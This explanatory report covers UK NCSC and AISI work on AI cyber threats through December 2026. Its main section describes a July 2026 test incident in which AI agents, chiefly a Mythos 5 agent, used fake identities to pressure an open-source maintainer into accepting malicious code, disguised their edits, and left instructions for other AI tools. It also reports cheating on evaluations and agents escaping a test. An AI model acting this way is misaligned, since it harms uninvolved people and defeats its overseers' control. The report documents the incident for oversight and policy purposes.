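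The NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Its first priority was for them to take systems off the internet if they did not need to be there, and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also wanted them to replace or disconnect old systems that they could no longer patch or monitor. The NCSC acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

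The post also estimated that open-weight models would probably reach comparable ability during 2027. Anyone can run such a model and remove its safeguards, so AISI's tests with safeguards off would then match what attackers could use. The estimate relied on AISI's work, which according to the NCSC put open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier. AISI's own published figure was four to seven months for one recent model, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Four to seven months after GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026 would be March to June 2027.

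That calculation may be too precise. The open-weight model matched a frontier model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but it matched only a November 2025 model on the longer ranges, where AISI had left vulnerabilities to find. The gap could be wider on a network like Zero Energy, which requires original research.

### What the NCSC sees in real attacks

The NCSC's formal assessments use different evidence from AISI's. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessment of the period to 2028, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and open sources. This evidence let analysts consider who was attacking and with what tools, which a cyber range cannot measure.

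British intelligence assessments also use a fixed probability scale, where "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90% and "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws with no existing fix. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable. Haigh's phrase "possible – perhaps likely" does not fit the scale, so it is better read as an expert's opinion than as a formal judgement.

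In the attacks the NCSC observed in November 2026, AI mostly made familiar methods faster. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an NCSC post on incidents in which AI agents tried to break into organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some services went down, and some attackers gained a foothold. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools were common. The attackers used cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Two weeks earlier, Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had described the vulnerabilities such agents were finding as "low sophistication and well understood".

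There is a large gap between those attacks and the original research on Zero Energy. Criminals may not yet be able to get the best models without safeguards, or they may not need them while so many organisations leave known weaknesses open. If lack of access is the reason, capable open-weight models arriving in 2027 would change the attacks considerably. Attackers who don't need better models would have less reason to change their methods, and patching known weaknesses would then do more good.

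When Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched its annual review on 3 November, he attributed the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, not to new methods of attack invented by AI, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In the review, the NCSC judged AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Four weeks later AISI reported that models had devised new techniques on Zero Energy. Horne's account still fits the attacks the NCSC has described in public, but it may soon be out of date.

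At the time of the review, software makers were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Burnham's figure for AI-assisted attacks reported in November suggests that this was changing.

### Pilots on government code

AISI's ranges can't show how useful a model would be to people who defend real systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, gave this as the reason for a pilot on the government's own software. It explained in *When AI Leaves the Lab* that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

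GC3 held weekly hackathons for a month. Teams from nine government organisations worked with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, using frontier models to search for flaws in code that departments had already published. The teams chose their own methods. One passed each body of code through six AI stages, each testing the conclusions of the previous one, and a person then checked the results. Another ran conventional scanning tools first, then used models to investigate how the individual flaws might combine into an attack.

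The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some were flaws that departments already knew about and had protected against, but others were new and serious. One was in the code behind an important digital service, where an outsider could post a specially written comment that made the project's automated system run the outsider's commands. An attacker might have used this to steal access tokens and alter the code. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

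GC3 concluded that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used. AISI's research had similarly found that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well if the task is well designed. The pilot also supports part of Chismon's argument, because the models produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the department's ordinary process for fixing software.

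The pilot used real code, but the teams did not try to break into live networks. Like Zero Energy, it therefore does not show whether a model could get past an alert security team. A second phase, still involving AISI and the NCSC, will include more departments and unpublished code. In November, the NCSC also launched Cyber Adversary Simulation, a scheme to help critical organisations test their defences against simulated attacks.

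### The encryption finding of December 2026

In early December 2026 the NCSC confirmed that AI had found new weaknesses in encryption algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat. The United States had briefed the NCSC on the weaknesses, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

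The news caused more alarm than it justified. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *this week in security* that web encryption was not broken, and blamed the panic on vague announcements and speculation. A mathematical weakness can make an algorithm easier to break but still leave it far too much work to break in practice.

It is unclear whether AISI helped make or confirm the discovery. The companies were testing unreleased models, which AISI often examines too, so its staff may have known about the weaknesses. But the NCSC's information came from Washington, and checking it required expertise in cryptography, which GCHQ had long before AISI existed.

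## Securing AI systems, and the test incident of July 2026

AI systems need the same protection as any other valuable software, but models also have weaknesses of their own. For example, an attacker can tamper with a model's training data or hide instructions in a document that the model will later read. The NCSC leads the government's advice on preventing such attacks, and AISI contributes research. In the summer of 2026 the NCSC also helped AISI itself, after AI agents in one of AISI's tests targeted people unconnected with the test.

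### The guidelines and the code of practice

In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life. During design, developers work out who might attack the system and how. During development, they check their suppliers and keep records of their data and models. Before deployment, they protect the model and the computers it runs on, test its security and plan for incidents. Once the system is in use, they monitor its behaviour and keep it up to date. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* lists controlling access to models and protecting sensitive data among the main principles. Suppliers bear most of the responsibility because customers can rarely inspect a model or correct its faults.

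DSIT developed the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice with the NCSC and published it in January 2025. The code is voluntary, although its main requirements use the word "shall". It has 13 principles and separates the duties of developers from those of organisations that operate a system or control its data. Under the code, developers have to assess threats, keep track of what needs protecting, test a system before release and make it possible for people to oversee it. Operators have to log what the system does and monitor it. At the end of a system's life, its owner has to dispose of the data and the model securely.

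The government wanted the code to become an international standard, and it largely has. ETSI, a standards body based in France with members around the world, turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, around the start of 2026. National standards bodies in Europe must adopt European standards, but companies do not have to follow them. The 2023 guidelines are still only joint advice from the agencies that signed them.

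Both documents mainly cover systems that someone intends to deploy, and DSIT's code is not intended for academics who build and test AI only for research. Neither document fits AISI's position well, because its staff use companies' models, turn off the safeguards and have the models attack simulated networks.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government, universities and companies that studies how to secure AI. Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, announced it in November 2024 with £8.2 million of initial government money.

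Outside government, Oxford University, the Alan Turing Institute and Queen's University Belfast supply research and train researchers. Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes, brings in start-ups and larger firms.

LASR's government partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and the AI Security Institute (AISI), but their individual roles are much less clear. In its research agenda, AISI lists LASR and the NCSC as separate partners and says such partnerships give it insight into existing threats. LASR is therefore better understood as a wider network that includes both bodies than as their joint project.

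AISI also publishes research of this kind under its own name. In October 2025 it reported on work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which suggested that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. The NCSC leads on advice and standards, but not on all of the research.

### Reporting flaws in safeguards

The clearest joint proposal on protecting AI systems was *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by AISI research scientist Robert Kirk and a colleague from the NCSC. It considers how far the software industry's way of handling security flaws would work for AI safeguards.

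A researcher who finds a flaw in software usually reports it privately to the maker and allows time for a fix before anyone publishes the details. Many companies pay for such reports through "bug bounty" programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounties for finding ways around their models' safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and AISI thought these could help as disclosure helps ordinary software. They hoped the programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release, when new ways around them keep appearing. They also warned that sorting through the reports takes a lot of work, and that a company needs sound basic security before it invites them.

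The proposal was advice to developers, and neither body set up its own reporting scheme. The comparison with software has limits, because a programmer can often fix a bug completely, while a developer who blocks one way around a safeguard may leave a similar one open. Disclosure does little for open-weight models, since the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### What happened in July 2026

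AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August 2026, a week after discovering it. Its researchers had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. They ran seven models a total of 122 times, on machines that were isolated from AISI's other systems but had access to the open internet. They had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), between 25 and 28 July agents in 10 runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations.

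| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of a sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which could have put the project's users at risk. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also contacted people directly and left instructions where it expected other AI tools to read them.

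The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. Its technical report added the qualification "to the best of our knowledge" (quoted in Willison, 2026). AISI accepted that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on vigilant people, none of whom had agreed to take part in a test.

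### How AISI found it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

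The response was fast, but the earliest unsanctioned actions dated from 25 July. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI stressed that no agent had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. In July, by contrast, OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems after an evaluation partner told them they had no internet connection and then connected them by mistake. AISI had connected its agents on purpose, so they did not have to escape the sandbox to go online.

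### What the NCSC said

The NCSC issued a statement on the day AISI published its report. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said recent incidents in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions were a serious reminder of the risks. He wanted developers and users to have strong safeguards, live oversight and plans for the unexpected from the start, and warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

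Whitehouse did not name AISI or any other organisation. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* presented his words as a response to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and described AISI's findings separately. But his criticism fits AISI closely, because its staff had relied on detection after the fact.

On 20 August the NCSC followed this with general advice on AI agents. It told organisations to limit what agents can reach, monitor their activity and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, written for chartered accountants, discussed this advice alongside AISI's report and concluded that businesses should restrict their agents' access to the internet. AISI's report also recommended the NCSC's free Early Warning service and Cyber Essentials.

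### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to complete their task, which AISI had made harder than it intended. In some runs, errors in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the errors are only part of the explanation. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

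AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This gave it some warning that agents would look for routes their testers had not intended, although cheating on a test is very different from deceiving strangers.

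It was harder to tell whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

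That is evidence against treating the incident as a simple misunderstanding. If a model can rationalise its actions by concluding that its victims are imaginary, testers cannot dismiss bad behaviour because the model concluded it was in a test. The investigators, who included Kirk, recommended counting such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure. The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. In late September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

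### The repair

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that several teams had worked on the repair with NCSC support, and that most evaluation could resume. The work covered AISI's security and how its staff make decisions about risk during tests.

AISI made the three changes it had promised in August. It tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also introduced live monitoring designed to flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Finally, it changed how it designs tests. Staff are to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance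 what it could do in that case, and check that the intended solution works.

AISI described the repair as a first phase and resumed only "most" evaluation, so some remained on hold. In August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour its staff might have missed. Anthropic's experience suggests such audits are difficult. The company first searched roughly 141,000 records of cyber tests but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

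Demanding cyber tests had returned by mid-November, when AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

### The NCSC as AISI's adviser

Before the incident, official descriptions of the relationship focused on threats from outside AISI. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the NCSC among the government experts who work with AISI to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. After July, the NCSC was also helping AISI protect other people from AISI's own tests.

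This was a sensible use of the NCSC, which already advised organisations on containing and monitoring software and knew about AISI's cyber ranges. AISI's main strength is in measuring models, and building a new team of security specialists there would have taken longer.

Still, the arrangement gave the NCSC a conflict of interest. It was helping to make AISI's testing safe enough to resume, but it also benefits when testing continues, because it uses the results in its public advice. The conflict is mild, since an escaped agent would embarrass the NCSC too, but it means the NCSC's support can't serve as an independent check on AISI. AISI had no obligation to follow the NCSC's advice, and outsiders can't know whether it accepted all of it.

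It is also unclear whether NCSC staff had examined AISI's test environment before July. They had reason to, because researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, had warned before the incident that giving outside evaluators access to frontier models was itself a security risk. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes their finding that companies and governments had no common framework for granting or revoking this access. RUSI was concerned about who could reach the models through an evaluator, while the July incident involved what the models could reach from inside one.

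### Whether anyone else reviewed it

Anthropic examined the records of all nine Mythos 5 runs and published its assessment on 23 October, the same day AISI published its investigation. Each organisation described the other's work as independent. Two analyses were useful, but neither organisation was a disinterested reviewer, because Anthropic made the model and AISI designed the test.

In August AISI said it intended to have METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, though the two were still settling its scope. No such review is known to have appeared by early December 2026. GitHub helped with the clean-up and confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

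### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced the two bodies' joint work on responding to incidents involving AI agents. It said a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle, and that responding would require new expertise. At the same time, ministers began looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

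AISI's incident was a near miss, because a maintainer stopped the malicious code by refusing it. AISI chose to disclose the incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with theirs. A reporting scheme would matter most for organisations that would prefer not to disclose incidents. The government had not yet decided who would have to report, or to whom.

*UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that some members of the House of Lords had called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The October announcement said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules to better protect hospitals, utilities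 and other essential services from AI, including systems that evade human control. It did not include the emergency shutdown powers.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and set the details later through secondary legislation, the rules they make under an act.

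Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause much more broadly, arguing that it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That could in principle provide the compulsory access that AISI lacks. The two readings may be compatible, since investigating an incident can require inspecting the company involved, and much would depend on the secondary legislation. In December, Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory frontier testing, which suggests that ministers did not plan to use the clause for routine tests before release.

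The bill was close to becoming law by then. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists the third reading in the Commons on 16 June 2026 and the committee stage in the Lords on 1 and 3 September. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. That is normally one of the last steps before royal assent, although a bill can go back and forth between the two Houses if they disagree. Any detailed rules on AI incidents would come later, after the consultation.
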